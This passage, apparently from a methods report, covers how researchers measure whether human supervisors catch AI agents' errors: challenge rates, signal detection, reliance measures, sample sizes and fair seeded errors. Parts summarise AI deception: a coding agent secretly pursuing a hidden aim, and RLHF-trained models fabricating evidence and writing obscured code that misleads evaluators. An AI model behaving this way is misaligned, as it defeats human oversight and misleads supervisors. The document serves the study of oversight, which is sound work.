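Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, measured a different kind of partial challenge. Twenty people each carried out 20 tasks with an agent that operated a web browser. They could take control at any point, perform some steps themselves and hand control back. The paper defines four measures for each user:

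- intervention frequency = number of interventions ÷ all actions by the user and the agent
- intervention intensity = the user's actions ÷ the agent's actions
- intervention position = the average point at which the user acted, as a fraction of the task's length
- handback rate = interventions after which the agent resumed ÷ all interventions

Suppose a task takes ten actions. The agent performs the first four, the user performs the fifth and sixth, the agent performs the seventh to ninth, and the user performs the tenth. The user intervened twice in ten actions, a frequency of 0.2. The intensity is the user's three actions divided by the agent's seven, or about 0.43. The user acted at positions 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, an average of 0.7. The agent resumed after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 0.5.

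These measures distinguish users who make a quick correction from those who give up on the agent and finish the job themselves. Guo and colleagues used them to sort users into four styles, including a "hands-off" group who never intervened in the recorded tasks. But the measures don't show whether intervening was necessary. Some users stepped in to correct mistakes, while others did so because they wanted a brand of toothpaste they hadn't mentioned or had to get the agent past a captcha. The measures would also give the same score to a user who watched every step and found nothing wrong and a user who had left the room.

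A person can also accept part of the advice and change the rest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians written cases of patients with sepsis, a dangerous condition caused by infection. The advice came from a prediction model, not an agent. Physicians chose a treatment from a grid that combined options for fluids with options for vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers classed each choice as the treatment the model mentioned, an adjacent treatment or something else. An adjacent treatment matched the advice on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician might give the recommended amount of fluid but add a vasopressor.

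Among physicians who saw a single recommended treatment, 27% of choices matched the recommendation, 33% were adjacent to it and 40% were further away. The rejection rate was therefore 73% if adjacent choices count as rejections, and 40% if they don't.

But physicians who saw no advice also chose adjacent treatments 33% of the time, so an adjacent choice doesn't by itself show that the advice influenced the physician. With advice, the share of adjacent choices was higher when the recommendation was poor (39%, compared with 26% without advice) and lower when it was good (21%, compared with 49%). Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and suggest that a recommendation physicians disagreed with prompted them to reconsider the case and improve on it.

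In 56.3% of decisions, the physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the treatments that an expert panel rated best. The figure would have been 31.8% if they had always followed the advice, so they didn't simply do as the model recommended. It is not clear that the advice helped, because physicians without it chose one of the best-rated treatments in 47.1% of decisions, and the difference could be chance. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent choices after collecting the data, and the increase under poor advice was not statistically significant by itself. When measuring deference without an expert panel's view of the best treatment, a shift towards the model's choice would show influence but not whether it was a mistake.

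### A coding scheme for experiments

These findings suggest recording each step separately for every seeded error, instead of recording a single yes or no. The table shows how a researcher might do this for the billing task.

| What to record | Possible codes | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Check | None beyond the compulsory ones, generic, or relevant to a requirement | Rerunning the supplied example is generic; testing a cancelled charge is relevant |
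| Evidence | Whether the supervisor saw anything that exposed the error | The code returns $40 when the total should be $0 |
| Recognition | Whether their words or actions show that they understood it | They tell the agent that refunds are missing |
| Response | Accepted, accepted with changes, questioned, corrected, rejected or escalated | They edit the line that handles refunds |
| Target | The seeded error, another fault or a preference | Refunds, as opposed to untidy variable names |
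| Outcome | Error removed, reduced or still present | An equal charge and refund now give $0 |

A supervisor challenges the seeded error if they withhold acceptance because of it, even if they can't fix it. By this rule, the four failed repairs in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment count as challenges. Rejecting the billing code only because of its variable names doesn't count, because the supervisor has kept the error out by luck. A request to "check your work" is a generic check, but "what happens to refunds?" is a challenge if the supervisor waits for a satisfactory answer before accepting the code.

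To identify the target of an objection, the coder has to link it to a specific action by the agent. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) did this with an AI model, which picked out the actions in recorded coding sessions that users had corrected, objected to or reverted. If a supervisor accepts an output with changes, the coder should record whether the changes affect the error. For graded decisions such as the sepsis treatments, it is also worth recording how far each decision was from the advice and what people who received no advice chose.

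The steps don't always happen in order. A supervisor may recognise an error by reading, without running any test, so coders should not assume that an earlier step happened because a later one did. Coders also need a record made at the time, such as messages, logs or a screen recording.

At least two people should code a sample independently. Baumann and colleagues' two coders did this for 90 prompts, and agreed on whether the user had pushed back in 94% of cases and on the type of pushback in 89%. Dissanayake and colleagues' coders, who identified people's strategies for checking, agreed 75% of the time. The small AI model that Baumann and colleagues then used for the full dataset matched the human labels on whether the user had pushed back for 79% of prompts, and on the type for 67%. A stronger model might do better, but in an experiment with 71 cases, a few coding mistakes can noticeably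 change the result.

Ideally, the coders should not know which outputs contain a seeded error. They should also apply the same codes to the sound outputs, because otherwise a supervisor who objects to everything would look just as good as one who can tell sound outputs from flawed ones.

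## Calculating challenge rates, false alarms and uncertainty

Once coders have marked every output as challenged or accepted, a few proportions summarise how the supervisor did. The challenge rate, H, is the share of misleading outputs that the supervisor challenges. The false-challenge rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that the supervisor challenges. Together with the base rate, p, which is the share of all outputs that are misleading, they determine the approval rate:

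approval rate = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are misleading. Two supervisors each challenge 2% of the sound actions, but one challenges 30% of the misleading ones and the other 90%.

| | Weaker supervisor | Stronger supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading actions challenged, out of 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Sound actions challenged, out of 990 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| All challenges | 22.8 | 28.8 |
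| Approval rate | 97.7% | 97.1% |

The weaker supervisor lets seven misleading actions through and the stronger only one, yet their approval rates differ by just 0.6 percentage points. That difference would disappear if the weaker supervisor challenged 2.6% of sound actions instead of 2%. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. If 1% of those prompts were dangerous, that approval rate would be consistent with any challenge rate from 0% to 100%, given a false-challenge rate between about 2% and 3%.

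The share of a supervisor's challenges that are justified is not a much better measure. It is 13% for the weaker supervisor and still only 31% for the stronger one. When misleading outputs are this rare, most of the challenges made by even an excellent supervisor will be unjustified.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor who rejects everything has a challenge rate of 100%, so H has to be read together with F. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, combines them into two more informative numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

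The theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion, and that the supervisor objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion of sound outputs follows a bell curve, and suspicion of misleading outputs follows one of the same width but with a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages.

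d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282, z(30%) is −0.524 and z(2%) is −2.054. For the weaker supervisor, d′ is −0.524 + 2.054 = 1.53, and c is (0.524 + 2.054) / 2 = 1.29. For the stronger supervisor, d′ is 3.34 and c is 0.39.

A supervisor with a d′ of 0 can't tell misleading outputs from sound ones. A positive c means that the supervisor needs more suspicion than the midpoint before objecting. Both supervisors object at the same point, 2.05 standard deviations above the average sound output. Their values of c differ because the midpoint moves up as sensitivity increases, so the difference doesn't show that the stronger supervisor is more suspicious by temperament.

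The weaker supervisor could also catch 90% of misleading actions by lowering the threshold. But with a d′ of 1.53, this would raise the false-challenge rate to 40%, so the supervisor would object to about 398 sound actions to catch nine misleading ones. Telling supervisors to be more suspicious changes their criterion. To improve their sensitivity, they need better evidence or need to use the evidence they have better.

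Kaufman and Murali's programmers recognised 49% of incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of correct ones, which gives a low d′ of about 0.62 and a c of 0.33.

The formulas break down when a supervisor catches every error or never objects to sound work, as often happens in short tests, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of challenges and 1 to the number of outputs. Someone who catches five errors out of five then has an H of 5.5/6, or 92%, while someone who catches 50 out of 50 has an H of 99%. The length of the test therefore affects the d′ of anyone with a perfect score, and the paper advises estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

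### When a low challenge rate is rational

Where a supervisor should set the threshold depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let M be the cost of missing a misleading output and N the cost of a needless challenge. After looking at an output, the supervisor believes there is a probability q that it is misleading. Accepting it costs qM on average, and challenging it costs (1 − q)N. Challenging is the better choice when

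q / (1 − q) > N / M

If missing a misleading output does ten times as much harm as challenging a sound one, the supervisor should challenge an output whenever the probability that it is misleading exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%.

That probability depends partly on the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal the odds before looking, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more common such a suspicious appearance is among misleading outputs than among sound ones. The supervisor should therefore object when

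likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [N / M]

Peh and colleagues give a fuller version that also counts the benefits of catching an error and of leaving sound work alone. With the two bell curves, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′. The table applies this to the two supervisors, assuming 1% of outputs are misleading.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless challenge | Best rates for the weaker supervisor (d′ = 1.53) | Best rates for the stronger supervisor (d′ = 3.34) |
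|---|---|---|
| 10 times | H = 23%, F = 1% | H = 84%, F = 1% |
| 100 times | H = 78%, F = 22% | H = 95%, F = 5% |
| 1,000 times | H = 99%, F = 77% | H = 99%, F = 16% |

If a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weaker supervisor does best by letting more than three-quarters of the misleading outputs through, because catching more would waste too much time on sound ones. The same supervisor actually challenges 30% of misleading outputs and 2% of sound ones, which would be about right if a miss were 14 times as bad. The best challenge rate for misleading outputs also falls when they are rarer. When a miss is 100 times as bad and the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the weaker supervisor's best challenge rate drops from 78% to 23%.

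People seem to adjust in this direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with data labelers, found that when the cases they were looking for (positives) were more common, they missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. When only 10% of items were positive, they missed an average of 51.1% of the positives. This doesn't show that they adjusted by the right amount, but a test in which half the outputs are misleading will probably overstate how many errors the same people would catch at a base rate of 1%. Combining more people's judgments didn't reduce the misses at the 10% rate. If three people each miss 51.1% and the majority decides, they miss 51.6%.

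Sensitivity is fixed in the table, but a supervisor can often raise it by checking more carefully. Suppose a check would turn the weaker supervisor into the stronger one, and that a needless challenge wastes five minutes. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless challenge, the check saves an average of about 1 minute 44 seconds per output, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the check saves 19 seconds. Complacency would mean skipping a check that takes less time than it saves, which a low challenge rate can't establish without estimates of how long the check takes and how much harm misses and needless challenges do.

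### Measures that need the person's own answer first

Signal detection theory shows whether people separate bad outputs from good ones, but not whether the AI changed their minds. To measure this, researchers often ask people to answer a question themselves, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used this procedure.

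Imagine that Clara answers 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, sees an agent's answers, and then makes her final decisions.

| Clara's first answer | Agent's answer | Cases | Clara's final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | Keeps the shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | Switches in 12, keeps her own in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Switches in 3, keeps her own in 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the shared answer |

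Two common measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas, are simple to calculate from this:

- agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI ÷ all decisions = 79/100
- switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement = 15/36, or 42%

Neither fraction depends on who was right. If Clara had switched in only three of the 24 cases where the agent could have corrected her, and in all 12 where it misled her, both fractions would be unchanged, but her final accuracy would be 59% instead of 77%.

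Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that do take correctness into account:

- relative AI reliance = switches to a right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right = 12/24, or 50%
- relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong = 9/12, or 75%

Clara challenged nine of the agent's 20 wrong answers, so her ordinary challenge rate is only 45%. Relative self-reliance leaves out the eight cases in which she had made the same mistake herself. Schemmer and colleagues argue that it matters, especially ethically, whether an AI talked someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway. That's a good reason to report relative self-reliance when studying the AI's influence. But all 11 unchallenged errors end up in the contracts, so the 45% is more informative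 for judging safety.

Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the studies they reviewed used these relative measures, and ten simply counted how often participants accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. The other two classified each outcome by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. Percentages for "over-reliance" may therefore not be comparable between studies, even when participants behaved identically.

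*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to these disagreements, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Using these rates as H and F gives a d′ of only 0.43 and a c of −0.63. (Berger and colleagues call accepting correct advice a "hit", which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.) By their figures, people ended up right in roughly 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

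These measures are hard to use with agents. People ask an agent to write a program so that they don't have to write it themselves, so there may be no first answer to compare with the final one. A researcher could instead ask people to predict something, such as which files the agent will need to change, but that would cover only part of the work. Asking for an answer first may also change how people treat the advice.

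### Comparing decisions with the best available ones

Clara was right 77 times, but would have been right 80 times if she had always followed the agent. She may have trusted it too little, or trusted it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024; not the Guo and colleagues who studied web agents) provides a way to separate these two problems by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the person's answer and the AI's.

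Scoring one point for each right answer, the calculation for Clara goes like this:

1. The baseline is the better of always following the agent (80) and always following Clara's first answer (68), so it is 80.
2. The benchmark is the score from choosing the better answer every time. Someone had the right answer in 92 cases, so it is 92. The most that careful choosing could add to the baseline is 12 points.
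3. Clara sided with the agent in 15 of their 36 disagreements. Someone who did so equally often, but in the 15 most suitable cases, would score 56 + 15 + 12 = 83.
4. Clara's reliance loss, from siding with the agent too rarely, is (92 − 83) / 12 = 0.75.
5. Her discrimination loss, from siding with it in the wrong cases, is (83 − 77) / 12 = 0.50.

The losses add up to more than 1 because Clara did worse than the baseline. Her main problem was trusting the agent too little, though she also accepted three wrong answers that she had originally got right. Counting only over-reliance would have made it seem that she should be more sceptical.

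Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Almost all of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them, so a low challenge rate would have been sensible.

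In the third reanalysis, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than those who saw the AI's prediction at once. Asking people for a first answer, which makes their reliance measurable, may therefore also improve that reliance.

The benchmark of 92 assumes that Clara could have worked out who was right in every disagreement, but sometimes she didn't have enough information to tell. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of figure as an upper limit and get a lower figure by grouping similar cases, finding the better choice for each group, and testing those choices on held-out data. The score also doesn't account for time, so someone who spends an hour on each contract can look better than someone who sensibly spends five minutes. The method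 works only for a choice between two answers, whereas a supervisor can usually accept an agent's work with changes.

### How much a small test can show

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. A simple 95% interval for a challenge rate measured on n seeded errors is

H ± 1.96 × √[H(1 − H) / n]

which in this case runs from 28% to 51%. The simple formula works badly for small tests and extreme results. For a supervisor who catches five errors out of five, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if five successes proved perfection.

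Peh and colleagues use an exact calculation to assess how often an AI can pass a test by itself, and show that five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45%. By the same arithmetic, a supervisor who misses 45% of errors still has about a 5% chance of catching five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that a supervisor misses fewer than one error in ten, a test would need 29 seeded errors, and the supervisor would have to catch all of them.

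Comparing two groups takes more. For a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of overlooking a real one, the number of seeded errors per group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [H₁(1 − H₁) + H₂(1 − H₂)] / (H₁ − H₂)²

| Challenge rates to tell apart | Seeded errors needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 40% and 50% | 385 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,531 |

At a natural error rate of 1%, researchers would need 38,500 outputs per group to get those 385 errors. So they usually seed errors much more often than real ones occur, even though that can make people more suspicious.

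Many trials are too small to detect the differences one would expect. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about trials that measure how access to AI changes people's performance. The median trial had 110 participants. A trial of that size, with two equal groups and one seeded error per participant, could reliably detect an increase in the challenge rate from 40% to about 66%, but would probably miss an increase to 50%.

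A result that isn't statistically significant may not rule out an effect that would matter in practice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no clear effect of explanations on how often people rejected wrong AI advice. They rejected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. But the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20, so explanations could lower the rate from 40% to roughly 32% or raise it to 44%.

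#### Repeated answers and different errors

These formulas assume that every answer is independent. If 20 people each face 20 seeded errors, there are 400 answers, but careful people will tend to catch many and careless people few. A common adjustment divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between answers from the same person. With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 answers are worth only about 83 independent ones. The margin around a 40% challenge rate grows from about 5 percentage points to more than 10. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their data should likewise resample whole people with all their answers. Guo and colleagues' procedure resamples individual observations, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

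Repeated answers from the same person aren't always a serious problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, 35 people had two usable attempts at a silent defect. Six repaired both, 16 repaired one and 13 repaired neither. If the two repairs were unrelated, about 17 people would have repaired exactly one, so the correlation was close to zero.

Repair rates varied much more between defects, from 8% to 75%, and the study used only six defects. Suppose challenge rates for different errors typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points. With six errors, the average is then uncertain by about 16 points in either direction, however many people take part. With 24 errors, the uncertainty falls to 8 points. A statistical model that lets both people and errors vary can account for this uncertainty, but it can't make up for having used too few errors.

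Ranking individual supervisors is harder still, because people differ in which errors they are good at catching. According to Peh and colleagues, the agent adds its own variation, since it can respond differently to the same request. Their formula for the number of tasks needed is

number of tasks = [R / (1 − R)] × (variation within a person across tasks ÷ variation between people)

where R is the desired reliability, from 0 to 1, and the variation within a person includes the agent's randomness and disagreements between markers. If scores vary four times as much within a person as between people, a reliability of 0.8 requires 4 × 4 = 16 tasks. A manager who plants two errors and compares the results is mostly measuring luck.

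### Why an early test does not estimate the long-run rate

A larger test gives a more precise estimate of how supervisors behave during the test, but they may behave differently after months with the same agent. They might learn its weaknesses, or stop checking its outputs. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

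They define four effects that a trial could measure at any given time. To see how these differ, imagine four groups of bookkeepers in the eighth week of a trial, with these invented results:

| Group | Invoices handled correctly in week 8 |
|---|---|
| A: have never used the agent | 90% |
| B: start using it in week 8 | 95% |
| C: have used it since week 1 | 88% |
| D: used it for seven weeks, then lost it | 86% |

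- The immediate effect is B minus A, or +5 points.
- The habituation effect is C minus B, or −7 points.
- The global effect is C minus A, or −2 points. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- The skilling effect is D minus A, or −4 points. A negative value means that people have become worse at working without the agent.

By week 8, the bookkeepers who had used the agent from the start were doing worse than those who had never used it. A one-day test would miss this and make the agent look helpful, because it would measure only the immediate effect. For challenge rates, the useful comparison is between groups B and C, because group A has no agent to challenge. If both groups receive the same seeded errors in the same week, a lower rate in group C suggests that exposure to the agent has made people less likely to object. Testing group C in week 1 and again in week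 8 would be less informative, because the invoices or the workload might also have changed.

Many trials instead decide at random, for each decision, whether to show the person the algorithm's advice. This gives researchers many comparisons from few people, but each person sees the advice less often than they would in constant use. Wang and Baiocchi model a person who grows more inclined to agree with an algorithm the more often it has helped, whether or not its current advice is right. Suppose constant use would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. Someone who sees the advice only half the time would develop an increase of about 10 points, so the trial would overstate the long-run challenge rate by about 10 points. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time, the trial would also understate the long-run gain in accuracy by about 8 points, because agreeing more often with a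 good algorithm makes people right more often overall, even though they also accept more of its errors.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Some people always have the algorithm, some never do, some get it at different times and others lose it at different times. The disadvantage is that each comparison uses only some of the participants. In their simulations of growing automation bias, when past exposure had a strong influence, the design needed about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising each decision. When the influence was weak, it needed about 3,678.

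Their framework also assumes that the algorithm makes a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, but agents do neither. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described both models and users' skills changing during a study. One complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI now from how well they would perform a few years after a model's release. If the agent improves halfway through a trial and supervisors challenge it less, the base rate of errors may have fallen, the remaining errors may have become harder to spot, or the supervisors may have stopped checking. Keeping some supervisors on the old version throughout would help separate these explanations.

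## Designing misleading outputs that test supervisors fairly

How often supervisors challenge an agent's outputs depends on which errors they face. The challenge rate ranged from 8% to 75% across Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. Researchers can write the errors themselves, collect them from real agents, take them from models whose training rewarded human approval, or let manipulative web pages mislead an agent.

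### Errors written by researchers

The simplest method is to introduce an error into a sound output. The researcher then knows exactly where the error is, which makes scoring easy. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents for scientific research, the researchers could score AI auditors mechanically because they knew which claims they had corrupted. Human reviewers of an agent-written paper used their own words to describe the problems they found, so the team needed a separate rubric to match those descriptions to the paper's faults.

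Researchers can also choose how many errors to plant among correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives. A planted error can also be a course of action instead of a single mistake. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of developers failed to detect that a coding agent was secretly pursuing a second aim.

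Invented errors may not resemble the ones agents make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how this mix compares with the errors in real papers. The mix can affect the results. The best system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93, and the seven that none of them found were all deletions. People may also have trouble noticing deletions, since a missing caveat leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. If so, a researcher who mostly inserts false statements would get a higher challenge rate than one who mostly removes true ones.

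### Real errors collected from agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used saved runs of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. The published figures imply that participants rejected 26 of the 48 wrong answers and two of the 48 right ones. The agent really made these mistakes, so there is no need to argue that they are realistic.

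It can be hard to establish that an agent's answer is wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Prices varied by day and were different for state residents, so several answers were defensible. In another study, the researchers chose questions meant to have a right or wrong answer, then realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable verdict on several of them. Participants' standards also varied. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". Counting that as complacency would be a mistake, because the participant saw the error and accepted it.

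Taking errors from the logs of ordinary work can also distort the measured detection rate. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) used logs from three experiments to identify who introduced each error and who caught it. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that a group of the team's agents introduced. Such a count leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which makes the human look more effective. But the agents may have fixed some errors before the human could object, which would make the human look less effective.

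### Models trained to win approval

Many language models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model, the "reward model", learns to predict their judgments, and training favours outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the judges overlook certain errors, training does not discourage those errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the remaining errors will therefore resemble those that people miss. Such a model could supply test errors that are hard to detect, even though nobody designed them to be.

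Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this idea with small models that are now well out of date. Some models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. Others wrote programs. The researchers recruited 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

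The comparison below includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training (558 seconds compared with 540), so a lack of effort doesn't explain the change.

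Two years later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models received no passages at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate and reflected realistic conditions for human evaluation, but they had not mentioned it in the published paper.

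When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The problem did not return when they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, so shortening the passages can't by itself explain the original result. They retrained a model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

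The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, although the criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces models like these. The test was also harsh, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Some evaluators may have had no realistic chance of finding the evidence against a wrong answer.

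### Agents misled by web pages

An agent can also pass on someone else's deception. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of its work and could approve by letting a recording continue or object by skipping the task.

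This method tests a danger agents face on real websites, and researchers don't have to tamper with the agent. But the agent may avoid the trap on its own. In an earlier phase without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In the supervised tasks, people avoided those 11 traps between 91% and 100% of the time. That was probably due in large part to the agent, so the other five traps are more informative about supervision.

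| Trap | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance on 14 of the 16 traps, but the paper's table shows an improvement on 10, no change on four and a decline on two.

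People could also avoid a trap without noticing it. They often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to people following the agent's chosen path and ignoring the rest of the page. To measure a challenge rate, researchers would need to select recordings in which the manipulation works on the agent, and ask supervisors why they objected.

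### What makes a test item fair

Wherever an error comes from, a competent person should be able to detect it with the evidence and time available. The output containing it should look sound on the surface, so that spelling mistakes or an odd layout don't give the error away. The error should also matter, because a sensible supervisor may let a trivial one pass. Each misleading output also needs a sound version that is as similar as possible apart from the error. If supervisors object to both versions equally often, they are probably reacting to the topic or the agent's tone rather than the error.

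Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest supplier that can deliver 40 office chairs by 30 June, counting delivery charges. The supervisor has five minutes and can open the three suppliers' one-page quotes, which contain these figures:

| Supplier | Chairs | Delivery | Total | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $3,680 | $180 | $3,860 | 24 June |
| Birch | $3,520 | $900 | $4,420 | 20 June |
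| Cedar | $3,360 | Free | $3,360 | 8 July |

A sound report would read, "Alder is the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, at $3,860 including delivery. Birch would cost $4,420. Cedar can't deliver until 8 July."

To seed an error, the researcher leaves Birch's delivery charge out of the total: "Birch is the cheapest supplier that can deliver on time, at $3,520 including delivery. Alder would cost $3,860. Cedar can't deliver until 8 July."

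The two reports have the same structure and tone. Following the false one would cost the buyer an extra $560, and checking the quote that reveals the error takes about a minute. The instruction to count delivery charges is essential because without it, the supervisor could reasonably think Birch was the right choice.

The researcher would spoil this item by changing Cedar's delivery date without providing Cedar's quote, because nobody could detect the error. A price of $35,200 would be too obvious, and an error of $2 wouldn't be worth anyone's time. The researcher should also write items in which the supplier with the lower price before delivery really is the best choice. Otherwise participants could learn to reject such recommendations without opening the quotes.

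Each supervisor should see only one version of the report, chosen at random. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly gave different people the same programming task, with either correct or defective code.

### Pretesting and differences in difficulty

Before the experiment, experts with plenty of time should confirm that the sound version is correct and the seeded version is wrong. If they disagree, the researcher should clarify the task or drop the item. Another group can read the reports without the quotes and guess which ones contain errors. If they do much better than chance, some surface feature of the reports is giving the errors away.

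The researcher then needs to test the items on people similar to the eventual participants, under the same time limit. Dissanayake and colleagues ran a pilot with six people, but it did not show how much their defects differed in difficulty. If each person saw two of the six defects, as in the main study, each defect would have had about two attempts, too few to tell a hard one from an easy one. Measuring an item's challenge rate to within about 20 percentage points can take 24 attempts. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested adding AI agents as pilot participants. Agents could reveal a badly worded task cheaply, but the errors they find hard may differ from those people find hard.

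Differences in difficulty between tests can produce false findings. Suppose supervisors always catch 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones. A test in January contains eight easy errors and two hard ones, and a test in March contains two easy errors and eight hard ones. The expected challenge rate falls from 68% to 32%, which looks like growing complacency even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Giving each test to half the supervisors in January and swapping the tests in March would remove this problem.

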